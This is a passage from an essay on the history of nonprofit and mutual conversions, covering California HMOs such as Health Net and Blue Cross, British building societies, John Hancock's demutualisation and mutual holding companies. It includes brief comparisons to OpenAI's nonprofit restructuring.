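Consumers Union objected that FHP's valuation was too low, and the California attorney general challenged it in court, but the conversion went through. By mid-1991 the state's Department of Corporations, which regulated HMOs, had approved 28 conversions.

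### Health Net and the outside bids

Health Net was much larger. With 840,000 members in 1991, it was the second-largest HMO in California after Kaiser. It had lost $60 million in 1987 and 1988, which used up two-thirds of its cash reserves. Its chairman, Roger Greaves, argued that a nonprofit in that position could not turn to investors for help. By 1990 Health Net had recovered and earned $42.6 million on revenue of $886 million.

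In March 1991 Greaves and 31 other managers filed a plan with the department to buy Health Net. They did not announce it, and the details came out only in May. The accounting firm Ernst & Young had valued the HMO at $108 million, following the department's general guidelines. A new charity, the California Wellness Foundation, would receive $15 million in cash and the rest over 15 years from the HMO's cash flow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Health Net's Plan to Shed Nonprofit Status Under Fire*. The managers would invest $1.5 million of their own money and would own the company.

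Paying the deferred $93 million would have taken $6.2 million a year before interest, about a seventh of Health Net's 1990 profit. The managers were therefore proposing to buy the HMO largely with its own money. If it was worth $300 million, they would have owned shares worth about $192 million on the first day.

Other buyers came forward once the plan was public. Pacific Mutual, a life insurer, offered at least $135 million, and Shamrock Investments, an investor group, offered $200 million. Humana, which ran hospitals, offered $225 million. Blue Cross of California proposed a merger without any cash. The Los Angeles Times' *Health Net Receives Another Buyout Offer* reports that Qual-Med, an HMO company from Colorado, then offered $300 million.

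Members of the buyout group dominated Health Net's board, which rejected Pacific Mutual and Shamrock, saying they might interfere with the HMO's work in preventive care. The managers also objected that competitors would load Health Net with so much debt that it would have to cut jobs, services and payments to doctors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Buyout Team Resists Offers for Health Net*. This objection was odd because the managers' own plan relied on 15 years of deferred payments, but it had some force against Qual-Med. Qual-Med had revenue of only $142 million in 1990 and had just raised $44 million in its IPO, so it would have had to borrow heavily or issue a lot of shares to pay $300 million.

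The department said that it could not force the board to consider any bid. The Los Angeles Times' *Directors of Health Net Shun 2 Offers* (1991) notes that the bidders could not bypass the board either, because there were no shareholders to approach. Republic New York faced much the same obstacle at Green Point two years later.

The bids were still good, though imperfect, evidence about the price, because a bidder, unlike an appraiser, risks having to pay the figure he names. A competitor may offer more than a plan is worth on its own because it expects to save on overheads or gain market power. A bidder who thinks the board will never accept can also name a high figure without expecting to pay it. But Shamrock, an investor group with less obvious savings to expect from a merger, offered almost twice the managers' figure.

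In June the department asked Health Net for a new valuation, and the managers submitted one of $127 million. Thomas Sayles, who had just taken over the department, spent months on the case and refused to meet any of the parties, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Agency Chief Tackles New Job, HMO Buyout Plan*. In the early 1992 settlement, the foundation received $300 million and 80% of the shares in the new company. The managers still paid $1.5 million, but they got 20% of the company instead of all of it.

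The sources disagree on some details. The American Prospect gives the first valuation as $104 million and the number of executives as 33, and it places the start of bidding after the department rejected the valuation. The 1991 newspaper reports, which place the bids before the rejection, are probably the better guide to the original plan. The American Prospect also describes the $300 million as cash, but some of it was probably debt. Health Systems International's *Form 10-Q* (1996), a quarterly report to investors, shows that Health Net's parent company later borrowed about $135 million to pay off part of the notes it owed the foundation.

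### What the managers' 20% was worth

According to The American Prospect, the shares that the managers had bought for $1.5 million were worth about $315 million in April 1996, but that figure is probably too high. Health Net had merged with QualMed in January 1994 to form Health Systems International, according to the company history *Health Systems International, Inc*. QualMed's shareholders owned part of the merged company, so a 20% stake in Health Net had become a smaller stake in a larger company.

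In early 1996 Health Systems International had about 48.5 million shares, of which the foundation held 25.7 million. If these came from the foundation's original 80%, the managers' 20% had become about 6.4 million shares. They were worth $193 million at $30 each, the price in a public offering that May. The figure of $315 million looks like 20% of the whole merged company, including QualMed's part. Greaves's shares also fit the lower estimate better. They were worth $31 million, about 100 times the $300,000 he had paid, while the lower estimate implies 128 times for the group and the higher one 210. The lower estimate assumes that neither the foundation nor the managers had sold much stock before then, though the company had bought back about 300,000 shares from managers that February.

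The managers soon turned much of their gain into cash. In the May offering, the company sold 3.2 million new shares to the public and set aside the $92.4 million it received to buy the same number of shares from the founding managers.

On these assumptions, the claims on Health Net changed as follows. The 1992 value of the foundation's shares is based on what the managers paid for theirs.

| Claim | Early 1992 | May 1996 |
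|---|---|---|
| Foundation's $300 million, paid or owed | $300 million | $300 million |
| Foundation's 80% of the shares | $6 million | $770 million |
| Managers' 20% of the shares | $1.5 million | $193 million |
| Total | $307.5 million | $1,263 million |

The managers gained about $191 million, or 20% of the rise in the total. If $307.5 million was a fair price in 1992, all of this gain came from growth after the conversion. Some evidence supports that price. It was close to the highest outside bid. If Health Net had paid tax at its successor's 43% rate, its 1990 profit would have been about $24 million, making the price 12 to 13 times earnings. In 1996 investors valued the merged company at about 14 times its current earnings. The managers' original $108 million was only about four and a half times the same 1990 earnings, although a buyer in 1991 could fairly point to the recent losses.

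The price may still have been a little low. Gary Yates and Thomas David, who ran the Wellness Foundation, wrote in a 2000 essay for Grantmakers In Health, a network of health foundations, that the transaction's initial size was about $350 million. This implies that the foundation's shares were worth some $50 million from the start and the managers' about $12.5 million. In that case, about $11 million of the managers' gain came from buying their shares for less than they were worth.

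Borrowing let the managers make $191 million on an investment of $1.5 million. Without debt, the same investment would have made less than $5 million. Someone paying cash for a fifth of the $307.5 million company would have needed $61.5 million to make the same gain. In effect, the charity lent the managers the difference by letting the company pay over time. If Health Net had failed, the managers would have lost $1.5 million and the foundation could have lost far more.

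It is impossible to say how much of the growth was the managers' doing. Some of it came from acquisitions. In the first quarter of 1996, newly acquired plans accounted for $75.5 million of the company's $164 million year-over-year increase in premium revenue.

### Keeping a stake for the charity

The 80% stake protected the foundation from errors in the valuation. If a regulator accepts $300 million for a business worth $400 million, a foundation that takes only cash loses $100 million. A foundation that also holds 80% of the shares loses $20 million, because most of the missing value is in its shares. In general, the charity's loss is the valuation error multiplied by the fraction of the shares it doesn't own. A stake also solves the problem of the thrift conversions, in which nobody held shares on behalf of the old surplus. OpenAI's nonprofit received a stake in 2025 too, though a much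 smaller one.

A stake alone gives the charity little say in how the company is run. After the merger with QualMed, the Wellness Foundation owned 53% of the company but had no part in electing the directors, because its shares carried no votes unless it sold them to someone else. In the May 1996 offering, it sold 6.7 million shares for about $200 million, which reduced its dependence on one company.

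The regulator also had to keep watching after the conversion. Health Net's parent adopted a new stock plan and issued extra shares to managers who had bought in at the conversion. In February 1993 the Department of Corporations told Health Net that this broke the terms of its approval, and in March it threatened to revoke the conversion. The threat worked because the department had attached conditions to its approval and could still withdraw it. The managers gave the shares back in April under protest. They later sued, and appealed after a court dismissed their case in 1995. If they had won, the shares would have come out of the foundation's holding.

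The California Wellness Foundation's assets eventually passed $1 billion, according to Yates and David. In *Our Story*, the foundation still reports assets of $1 billion and says it gives away about $43 million a year.

### Blue Cross of California: a conversion under another name

The Health Net settlement made conversion much more expensive, and Blue Cross of California, the state's largest health insurer, argued that it wasn't converting. In 1992 it proposed a "restructuring" in which it would move about 90% of its assets into a new company, WellPoint Health Networks, sell about a fifth of the shares to the public and keep the rest. Because the nonprofit would continue to exist, Blue Cross claimed that it owed nothing to a foundation. The Department of Corporations, which had tripled Health Net's payment to charity earlier that year, approved the restructuring in December.

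The nonprofit, Blue Cross, still owned 80% of the plan's value, so nobody had bought it cheaply, as the executives had at PacifiCare. The problem was that the nonprofit's managers would be supervising themselves. Blue Cross's shares had ten votes each, which gave it 98% of the votes in WellPoint. Its chairman, Leonard Schaeffer, was also to be WellPoint's chairman and chief executive, and senior Blue Cross executives were to fill five of the other eight board seats.

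It's less clear what the managers stood to gain personally. According to The American Prospect, the proposal included generous stock options for top executives. The Los Angeles Times reported before the offering that Blue Cross had dropped the option plan after talks with the department, although managers could still buy shares like anyone else. Both reports are probably right, but about different stages of the plan.

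Phillip Isenberg, who chaired the judiciary committee of the State Assembly, then got Blue Cross to promise at least $5 million a year in charitable donations for 20 years. That adds up to $100 million, which is probably what later accounts describe as Blue Cross's opening bid. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reports that WellPoint's shares traded at about $30 in November 1995, which made the nonprofit's 80 million shares worth about $2.4 billion. A foundation that gave away 5% of that sum a year, the legal minimum for most private foundations, would spend $120 million annually.

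Gary Mendoza, a new commissioner, reopened the matter in August 1993 by asking Blue Cross how it would meet its charitable duties. In May 1994 he told Blue Cross that its answers were inadequate. Consumer groups, the state medical association and unions joined the campaign. That September Blue Cross agreed to put all of the nonprofit's assets into a foundation, and the dispute was then over who would run the foundation.

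### Who would sit on the boards

Blue Cross wanted its own directors to become the foundation's directors. It also wanted to set the foundation up under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, which covers groups that engage in politics, such as the National Rifle Association. Such a foundation could have contributed to election campaigns and paid for research useful to Blue Cross's business. It would also have faced weaker conflict-of-interest rules than ordinary charities, which fall under the much stricter section 501(c)(3).

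Who sat on the foundation's board mattered because the foundation would be WellPoint's largest shareholder. The board would decide when to sell the shares and whether to support a takeover. If its members were the same people who had run Blue Cross, WellPoint's managers would have little to fear from them.

The national Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association strengthened Blue Cross's position. In June 1994 it voted to let member plans become for-profit companies, and it later announced rules that protected their managers from replacement. The rules were also meant to give a plan's old directors a large majority on its new foundation's board and control over any sale of shares. The association owned the Blue Cross name, one of the plan's most valuable assets, so Mendoza couldn't ignore the rules even if he objected to them.

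The solution was to create two foundations. One, now called The California Endowment, is a 501(c)(3) charity that was to receive over $2 billion. New, independent members would make up the majority of its board. Three search firms managed the selection and the commissioner oversaw it. The other, now the California HealthCare Foundation, is a 501(c)(4) organization, and former Blue Cross directors were to hold a majority of its board seats. In exchange, they accepted a charter that bans political activity and lobbying and imposes the stricter conflict rules, and they cannot change these provisions without the attorney general's approval.

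In 1995 WellPoint agreed to merge with Health Systems International as part of a set of agreements that also included the plan for funding the two foundations. The merger collapsed that December. Company officials blamed a power struggle between Schaeffer and Malik Hasan, the head of Health Systems, over their future roles and senior managers' pay. Hasan also accused WellPoint of failing to disclose executives' stock options worth more than $40 million, which WellPoint called "grossly inaccurate and groundless", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Health Systems' Hasan Accuses WellPoint of Fraud in Deal*. The parties had to draw up the funding plan again, and Blue Cross completed its conversion in 1996.

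The foundations received a total of over $3.2 billion in cash and WellPoint shares, according to Consumer Reports' *Blue Cross and Blue Shield* (2013), and independent consultants helped the department establish the market value. Governing's *Stinging the Blues* credits much of the result to political blunders by the company, which had insulted Isenberg and irritated the governor. But the law also favored Mendoza. The same agency had approved the restructuring in December 1992 without requiring any payment to a foundation, and changing that outcome took a different commissioner and organized pressure.

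A 1995 California statute modeled on the Blue Cross settlement made the outcome of conversions less dependent on the commissioner. It set a framework for reviewing them so that a nonprofit HMO's assets stayed in charitable use. Yates and David describe the regulator's task as ensuring that the charity gets fair market value and fair terms, and that no insider profits improperly.

Even when boards were honest, people disagreed about whom conversion foundations answered to. Some argued that the public was in effect the donor and should have a say in governing them. The State Assembly passed a bill to merge the assets of all the state's health conversion foundations into a single public one, but it died in the Senate. Yates and David objected to the term "conversion foundation" because it encouraged people to believe the money was public. They wanted outsiders to scrutinize a conversion before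 its approval and then leave the trustees alone. The dispute reached beyond California, since sales and conversions had produced over 125 such foundations by 1999, according to *New Foundations in Health* (Nelson, Otten and Sirica, 1999).

A foundation replaces the money that a nonprofit held, but it does not run the health plan. The American Prospect reports that in 1995 Blue Cross of California spent 73% of its revenue on health care, against 97% at Kaiser, which remained nonprofit. The conversion did not necessarily cause the gap, because Kaiser also ran its own medical practices and was a very different kind of plan. According to the Milbank Quarterly's *In This Issue*, Hall and Conover studied Blue Cross conversions and found little sign of harm to the price or availability of care. Doctors and hospitals suffered most, because the converted plans demanded deep discounts.

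### Georgia, Virginia and Colorado

In other states the results varied widely. California Healthline's *Blue Cross/Blue Shield* quotes a description of "a messy process" whose outcomes depended on lobbying, consumer groups and the leanings of officials.

Georgia's Blue Cross, which had converted in 1996 under the state's lenient 1995 law, settled the community groups' lawsuit in July 1998 by agreeing to endow a foundation. On the same day the company, by then called Cerulean, announced that WellPoint would buy it. Policyholders had received shares only if they responded to an offer, and those who had missed out then sued too. While the sale was delayed, WellPoint raised its bid. By the time the sale closed in 2001, the foundation's endowment had grown to $124 million, from at most $80 million in the settlement, according to Consumer Reports. Under the settlement, the consumer groups and the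 company each chose three members of the foundation's board, and Georgia nonprofits named the other three.

Virginia accepted $175 million from its Blue Cross plan, Trigon, without an independent valuation. The money went into the state's general budget rather than to a health charity, though accounts differ on whether it paid for education or debt. New York later took this approach much further with Empire Blue Cross. Regulators could also refuse a conversion, as Maryland's later did with CareFirst.

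Colorado had passed a law before its Blue Cross plan converted, and its regulators began hearings on the plan's market value. The managers then agreed to sell to Anthem, another insurer, which pledged $100 million to a foundation. After other buyers showed interest, Anthem raised its offer to match a rival's $155 million. The state's former insurance commissioner told Governing that bidding probably measures a company's worth better than hearings or audits. But the plan had promised to pay Anthem large fees if the plan withdrew from the deal, which discouraged other bidders. As at Health Net, where managers had ignored the competition, the people running the nonprofit controlled how much competing bids could affect the sale.

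## Building societies and insurers, 1986–2007: members receive shares

In 1974, American regulators abandoned the free distribution of shares for savings banks and gave members a right to buy them instead. British building societies and many North American life insurers gave their members free shares.

The offer price matters much less when members receive free shares. Suppose a mutual gives its members 80 million shares and sells another 20 million to the public for $20 each, and the shares turn out to be worth $30. The new investors gain $200 million at the members' expense. If the same mutual had converted like an American savings bank, the buyers would have gained its whole prior value of $2.6 billion (100 million shares at $30, less the $400 million raised).

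Members lose this protection if they take cash instead of shares, or if a parent organization holds the shares on their behalf, and both happened. These organizations all had members, so their formulas for dividing shares don't apply directly to a charity such as OpenAI's, but their problems with valuation, executive pay and control are closer to OpenAI's.

### Abbey National and the free shares

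A building society takes in savings and lends money to people buying homes. The first ones, in Birmingham in the 1770s, were clubs whose members paid into a fund every month and closed it once everyone had a house. Later societies were permanent and took money from savers who never meant to borrow. Savers wanted high interest rates and borrowers wanted low ones, but all of them were members with one vote each.

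The Building Societies Act 1986 let a society become an ordinary company if more than 75% of the votes favored it. To keep out people who joined just for the payout, it also required savers to have been members for two years before they could share in the society's value.

Abbey National, then the second-largest society, was the first to convert, in 1989. It had first gone to court to get around the two-year rule, and won. The law still stopped a society from paying cash to members of less than two years' standing, but the society could give them free shares, which they could sell. Margaret Thatcher's government declined to close the loophole. A board that needs 75% of the votes has reason to fight for newcomers to be included, because it wants as few disappointed members as possible.

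Every qualifying member of Abbey National received 100 free shares, worth £130 at the offer price. Some members campaigned against the conversion anyway. The economist John Kay wrote in 1991 that the managers treated these members as a nuisance and spent heavily on public relations advisers and lawyers to deal with them.

A flat grant of this kind is very attractive to people with little money. A £100 deposit could earn £130 at Abbey National, compared with about £6 at a typical thrift under the American rules of 1961, which paid out in proportion to deposits. A saver with £1,000 could therefore deposit £100 at each of ten societies. If three later converted on Abbey National's terms, the saver would collect £390 in shares and still have the £1,000. The British called such people carpetbaggers. Their numbers grew in the 1990s, and they moved from one society to the next as conversions spread.

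Ten societies converted between 1989 and 2000. The ones that converted from 1995 to 1999 held about two-thirds of all building society assets in 1994.

| Society | Year | How it converted | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbey National | 1989 | Floated on the stock market | Santander bought it |
| Cheltenham and Gloucester | 1994 | Sold to Lloyds Bank | Its branches went to TSB in 2013 |
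| National & Provincial | 1995 | Sold to Abbey National | The name disappeared |
| Alliance & Leicester | 1997 | Floated | Santander bought it in 2008 |
| Bristol and West | 1997 | Sold to Bank of Ireland | Its savings accounts and branches went to a building society in 2005 |
| Halifax | 1997 | Floated | Became part of HBOS in 2001 and of Lloyds in 2009 |
| Northern Rock | 1997 | Floated | The government nationalized it in 2008 |
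| Woolwich | 1997 | Floated | Barclays bought it |
| Birmingham Midshires | 1999 | Sold to Halifax | Survives as a brand |
| Bradford & Bingley | 2000 | Floated | The government nationalized it in 2008 |

### Assigning the windfall to charity

In the late 1990s, Nationwide and most other societies whose boards wanted to stay mutual began requiring new members to agree to give any conversion windfall to charity. This requirement usually applied for the first few years of membership.

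Excluding newcomers from the payout would have been a worse defense against conversion than having them assign their windfalls to charity. Suppose a society with a million members would pay out £1 billion, or £1,000 each. If it excludes 400,000 recent members, the other 600,000 get £1,667 each and have more reason to vote for conversion. If the recent members instead assign their windfalls to charity, the older members still get £1,000 each and the charity gets £400 million.

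Over time, the rule also increases the share of members who would gain nothing from a conversion. If a tenth of the members leave every year and new ones replace them, about 41% of members will have joined under the rule after five years. If two-thirds of that group vote against a conversion, it cannot reach 75%. In practice, many of them would probably not vote, which would leave the decision to members who do stand to gain.

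No society has floated on the stock market since Bradford & Bingley in 2000, and 42 independent societies remained in July 2026. Nationwide alone had assets of £382 billion. The rule therefore seems to have worked, at least against carpetbaggers, who had no reason to join once the quick profit was gone. It's unclear how much credit it deserves, though, because most of the big societies whose managers wanted to convert had already done so by 2000, and share prices then fell for three years.

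The rule also did not apply to members who had joined before it or to managers, who could still get company-style pay from a conversion. It restricted individual members but left the surplus available for distribution. Britain later introduced asset locks, which limit distribution of the surplus itself.

### Interest rates, pay and survival

A mutual has no shareholders to pay, so it can in principle charge borrowers less than a bank does and pay savers more. British building societies had largely stopped doing this before they converted. In a 1997 study for the Bank of England, Boxall and Gallagher found virtually no difference between the mortgage rates that banks and building societies advertised from 1984 to 1997. The societies earned at least as much on their assets as banks did, and because they had no shareholders to pay, their reserves grew quickly. Boxall and Gallagher found this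 "difficult to reconcile with conventional theories of mutual behaviour".

Llewellyn suggested in 1996 that some societies might have kept their margins high to be worth more in a conversion. A society with £10 billion of mortgages that charges half a percentage point more than it needs to adds £50 million a year to its surplus. After ten years it has an extra £500 million to distribute, and the people who receive it may not be those who paid it. This is only a suspicion, since a cautious board might also build up reserves, but insiders can prepare a conversion this way long before they announce it.

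Heffernan, an economist at Cass Business School, found in 2003 that converted building societies set mortgage and savings rates that favored shareholders over customers, and that the remaining mutuals consistently offered better rates. Crofton and colleagues found a similar pattern among American credit unions, which are cooperative banks. About thirty had converted by 2012, and they tended to raise their loan rates and lower their deposit rates afterwards.

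Whether a member gained overall depended on the size of the windfall and how long they remained a customer. A borrower who owes £50,000 and pays an extra quarter of a percentage point in interest loses £125 a year. Free shares worth £130 would offset about one year of this loss, and shares worth £1,000 would offset eight. Savers could move their money after collecting the shares, but borrowers could not leave so easily. Tayler (2003) thought borrowers could have worked out with a few simple sums that they would probably pay back the windfall through higher interest.

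Conversion let societies pay their executives as other companies did, including with share options. Tayler considered this a powerful factor in managers' decisions to convert. Rasmusen had argued that managers' perks do not grow in proportion to a mutual's size, so managers of large mutuals gain more from conversion and give up few extra perks. Consistent with this, many of the largest British societies converted, while most small ones did not.

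By the end of 2008, four of the six floated societies had become part of other banks, and the government had nationalized the other two. Two failures out of six is a bad record, but it doesn't show that mutuals would have done better. The financial crisis also pushed several mutual societies into mergers, and the Dunfermline had to transfer most of its assets to Nationwide in 2009. Virgin Money bought most of Northern Rock's business in 2012, and Nationwide, a building society, now owns Virgin Money.

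### Dividing an insurer among its policyholders

The main wave of American insurance conversions began with The Equitable in 1992. Retirement Income Journal's *The Feeling Was De-Mutual* counts 37 major life insurers that converted in the 1990s and early 2000s. Prudential, the largest, had about 11 million policyholders when it converted in 2001. It gave them 454.6 million shares, about 80% of the company, and sold another 110 million to the public at $27.50. Policyholders received an average of about 41 shares each, worth about $1,100 at that price.

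Insurers needed a way to divide the shares between someone with a small burial policy and someone who had paid large premiums for forty years. John Hancock Mutual Life Insurance Company, in Boston, used a common method, which John Hancock Financial Services' *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (1999), a draft prospectus, describes. In simplified form:

shares = 17 × voting policies + variable pool × (contribution to surplus / total contributions)

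The fixed part compensates policyholders for their votes, which are equal regardless of policy size. The variable part compensates them for the surplus. A policy's contribution to surplus is roughly its premiums and investment income to date, minus its claims, expenses and dividends. Actuaries usually also count expected future contributions.

If the variable pool is 200 million shares and all contributions total $5 billion, a policy that contributed $2,500 gets 100 variable shares and 17 fixed ones, or 117 in total. A policy that contributed $250 gets 10 variable shares and the same 17 fixed ones, or 27 in total. The smaller policy contributed a tenth as much but gets 23% as many shares, so the fixed part is fairly generous to small policyholders.

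Some state laws used a simpler measure, the policyholder's share of all premiums over the previous three years. This is easier to check, but it leaves out what the policy cost the insurer and what the policy contributed before those three years.

To keep out carpetbaggers, Hancock limited eligibility to owners of policies that were in force on August 31, 1999, the day the board adopted the plan, and still in force at the end of that year. Abbey National's successful lawsuit had left British societies without a reliable rule of this kind.

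### What a closed block protects

Many policyholders had also bought participating policies, which pay a yearly dividend when the insurer does well. These dividends lower the real cost of the insurance. Once an insurer has shareholders, its managers have a reason to cut the dividends and keep the money for the shareholders.

A closed block is a pool of assets that an insurer sets aside for policies that pay dividends when it converts. At Hancock, the assets, together with future premiums, had to be enough to pay the guaranteed benefits and keep dividends at their 1999 level if investment returns, deaths and cancellations did not change. If results were better than expected, policyholders would get higher dividends, and shareholders could not take the excess. If results were worse, dividends could fall, but Hancock had to cover any shortfall in guaranteed benefits from its other funds. The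 state insurance commissioner had to approve any change in the investment policy and almost any transfer of assets out of the block. The block was to continue until its last policy ended, unless regulators agreed to close it sooner.

At the end of September 1999, the block would have had about $9.2 billion in assets and $11.7 billion in liabilities. The policies were not short of money, because future premiums would help to pay for them. Hancock expected the difference to become profit as the policies ran off, although it would have to pay many of the block's running costs with money from outside the block.

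The closed block protects what policyholders expected as customers. Their claim as owners depended on the shares.

### John Hancock: cash for those who did not reply

Hancock went public on January 27, 2000, selling 102 million shares, about 31% of the company, at $17 each. By late that morning the price had risen only 4%, according to CNNfn's *Hancock IPO opens flat* (2000), a small gain compared with those in thrift conversions.

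Policyholders could choose between shares and cash, but the plan treated anyone who didn't ask for shares as preferring cash. Hancock paid cash to the smallest holdings first, until the money set aside ran out. Schiff's Insurance Observer, a newsletter whose editor had testified against the plan, reports that 62% of policyholders did not vote and that Hancock cashed out 75% of them at $17 a share. A year later the shares stood at $34.40. In March 2001 they closed at $36.02, according to John Hancock Financial Services (2001).

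The 75% figure refers to people, not shares. In its draft prospectus, Hancock expected to pay cash or policy credits in place of 68.8 million shares. After the offering, the company had about 316 million shares, of which policyholders held about 214 million. If the estimate held, the 75% had been allocated only about a quarter of the shares Hancock set aside for policyholders. Someone allocated the minimum of 17 shares received $289, but the shares would have been worth $585 a year later. Someone allocated 65 shares received $1,105 instead of $2,236. People with large allocations who threw the forms away often did better, because there wasn't enough cash for them and they received shares anyway.

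Hancock's chairman, Stephen Brown, justified this arrangement by testifying that many of the policyholders were old, held small policies and probably had no brokerage account. But the same plan promised holders of up to 99 shares a chance to sell them later without commission, which would have solved most of this problem. Policyholders also owed tax on cash when they received it, but not on shares.

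Schiff valued the shares at $35 and estimates that selling them at $17 cost policyholders $1.8 billion, which is the $18 difference multiplied by 102 million shares. Most of the loss would have fallen on the people whom Hancock cashed out. Some would have fallen on those who kept their shares, because Hancock was selling new shares for less than they were worth.

The valuation of $35 had some support. Morgan Stanley, Hancock's own investment bank, estimated in June 1999 that the shares would trade at $26.66 to $33.33 and that their full value was higher. According to Schiff's Insurance Observer, Hancock left this estimate out of the 317 pages it sent to policyholders before the vote. In court, lawyers for the directors argued that nothing showed the directors had seen it. The board adopted the final plan two months after the estimate, so the comparison with $17 is valid only if Morgan Stanley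 assumed about the same number of shares.

Shares in other newly converted insurers rose too. By September 2000, an investor who had bought shares in six newly converted insurers, including Hancock and four Canadian companies, at their offer prices had gained about 114%, according to Society of Actuaries (2000) figures. An investor who had bought at the end of each company's first day of trading would still have gained 72%. An index of life and health insurers had meanwhile fallen by about 20%, so the market seems to have undervalued the new companies as a group.

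Schiff goes further and attributes virtually all of Hancock's rise through 2002 to the low offer price. But in his own chart, Hancock's shares did slightly worse than those of comparable life insurers over the same period, so a general recovery in insurance shares probably accounts for a good part of the rise. This matters little to the people who received cash, because with shares they could have waited for the recovery.

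Hancock didn't need much of the money it raised. Its chief financial officer told the business magazine CFO that it could have raised more capital but "didn't see a use for it", and analysts told the magazine that many of the offerings had raised little more than the cash needed to pay off policyholders. By the end of 2002, Hancock had spent over $1 billion buying back shares at an average of $35.80, about twice what it had sold them for.

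### What Hancock's managers gained

Hancock's plan had sensible rules against quick gains by insiders. Executive officers and directors could not buy shares until the stock had traded for 21 days, and they could not sell for two years. They could receive no options or free shares in the first year. They had to buy in the market, whereas managers at a thrift bought at the offer price and shared in the first-day gain.

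Hancock's price rose slowly, however, and the 21 days made little difference. Shortly after the offering, David D'Alessandro, who soon became chief executive, bought 126,950 shares with money borrowed from the company, according to Insurance Journal (2003). If he paid about $17, the shares cost him $2.2 million and were worth $4.4 million a year later. He and the other executives were safe from a takeover, because the plan barred anyone from acquiring 10% of the company for two years and required approval from both the board and the state in the third. In September 2003, some months after the restrictions ended, the Canadian insurer Manulife agreed to buy Hancock for $37.60 a share, 18.5% above the market price, according to Investment Executive's *Manulife to buy John Hancock*.

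D'Alessandro's pay rose far more than his shares did. He earned $1.8 million in 1998 and $1.7 million in 1999. Schiff estimates that he earned about $100 million in total from 2000 to 2003, or roughly 14 times as much per year. This is one company, and the estimate comes from its harshest critic, but even if the true total were half as large, his annual pay would have risen about sevenfold.

Massachusetts law barred officers and directors from receiving anything beyond their "usual regular salaries and compensation" for promoting a conversion. Hancock nevertheless gave D'Alessandro an incentive award of $1.96 million and listed its successful conversion first among the reasons. In 2003 a shareholder sued, alleging that the directors had rewarded executives for the company's performance in its first year even though Hancock's plan ruled this out, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Hancock Sued Over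 Exec Pay* (2003). Hancock's lawyers replied that the law banned payment for promoting the conversion, not payment for value that the offering had created. If a court accepted this distinction, the ban would have very little effect, since a board can describe almost any bonus as a reward for value.

### Accounts that make an insurer look poorer

The market priced Hancock's shares, so its managers did not set the company's value alone. Managers have more influence over the valuation when they are the buyers and there is no market price, because the valuation then depends heavily on accounts that they prepare.

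Mayers and Smith (2004), in *Incentives for Managing Accounting Information*, examined 63 conversions of property and liability insurers, which cover risks such as fire and car accidents. The evidence that insurers had managed their accounts was strongest where executives became the main shareholders after the conversion. The insurers did this mostly by adjusting their liabilities and choosing which investment losses to record, and they didn't change how they settled claims.

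A property insurer's largest liability is its reserve, an estimate of what it will pay for claims it hasn't settled yet. Suppose an insurer has $100 million in assets and a reserve of $70 million, which leaves a surplus of $30 million. If its managers raise the estimate by 10%, the reserve becomes $77 million and the surplus falls by almost a quarter, to $23 million. The managers then buy the insurer at a price based on the smaller surplus. If the claims turn out to cost $70 million after all, the extra $7 million becomes profit for the new owners. Managers can also make the surplus look smaller by selling investments that have lost value and keeping those that have gained.

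Managers may have had honest reasons to be more cautious just before a conversion, and a pattern across 63 insurers cannot prove what any one manager intended. But caution alone wouldn't explain why the pattern was strongest where executives were going to own the company. At Health Net, too, the managers who wanted to buy the plan started from a valuation well below what outsiders offered.

### Mutual holding companies

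Some insurers sold shares without giving their members anything by using a mutual holding company, in which a parent owned by the members keeps a majority of the votes and outside investors buy shares in the business. Racz's 1998 law review article *No Longer Your Piece of the Rock* counted fifteen states that had recently allowed this for insurers. Such laws required the parent to keep 50.1% of the votes but let investors own up to 100% of the equity, the right to the company's profits and value.

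Supporters said members lost nothing, because they still controlled the business through the parent. Racz replied that members could not sell this control and had one vote each, which gave them little chance against the managers. Some members were allowed to buy shares, but when the Iowa insurer AmerUs converted, only 1,800 of its 323,000 policyholders (about 0.6%) did, an even lower rate than at the thrifts.

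Racz accepted that the structure had advantages. A full conversion could take up to two years and required a difficult calculation of every policyholder's share, which a small insurer might not be able to afford. But the structure also benefited managers. The older laws typically let them buy no more than 5% of the shares, while a bill in New York would have allowed 18%, and many of the new laws didn't limit their options at all. Nobody could take over the company without the parent's consent. Hancock, whose chairman argued publicly for a mutual holding company law in Massachusetts, increased its lobbying spending sixfold in 1997, to $297,000. It later chose a full conversion.

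Most of the evidence on how members fared comes from savings banks, which had used the structure since the late 1980s. In theory, it solves the problem that made fair prices impossible in a full thrift conversion. Suppose a savings bank has a surplus of $59 million. The parent takes 59 million shares, and investors buy 41 million new shares at $1 each. The bank then has a net worth of $100 million and 100 million shares, so the investors have paid $1 for each $1 of net worth, and the old surplus stays with the parent.

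The surplus can still pass to outside investors through dividends. Savings banks could not pay dividends to their depositors, so the parent would often waive its share of a dividend while the outside investors collected theirs. *Mutual Holding Companies* (Carow, Cox and Roden, 2003) gives an example of a bank with two shares, one for the parent and one for investors. The bank pays a dividend of 25 cents per share for four years and is worth $20 in the fifth. If both shares receive the dividends, each is worth $7.00 today at an interest rate of 10%. If the parent waives its dividends, the money stays in the bank, and the parent and the investors split it equally at the end. The investors' share is then worth $7.40 and the parent's $6.60. The investors own half the shares but get 53% of the value, and the gap widens with larger dividends or a longer wait before the split.

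The researchers compared 61 savings banks that formed mutual holding companies between 1988 and 2000 with 311 that converted fully. In the first year after the offering, 93% of the holding company banks paid dividends, compared with 74% of the fully converted banks. Their dividends averaged 3.3% of book value, compared with 1.4% for the fully converted banks. Differences in profits, capital and size did not explain the gap.

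A 1995 rule change provides better evidence. The Office of Thrift Supervision began requiring the parent's stake to grow to make up for waived dividends. New holding company banks had paid dividends 3.2 percentage points higher than comparable full conversions did, and the gap fell to 1.4 points after the change. The price investors paid relative to book value also fell. When the agency withdrew the rule in July 2000, shares of the affected banks rose by about 0.9% on average. The gain was small and the group had only 24 banks, but the agency had rarely enforced the rule for ordinary dividends, so investors had less to gain from its removal.

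Before 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit parent was in a roughly similar position. It too could keep its majority of the votes while its share of the value shrank, although the arithmetic was different because the arrangement involved caps on investors' claims rather than waived dividends.

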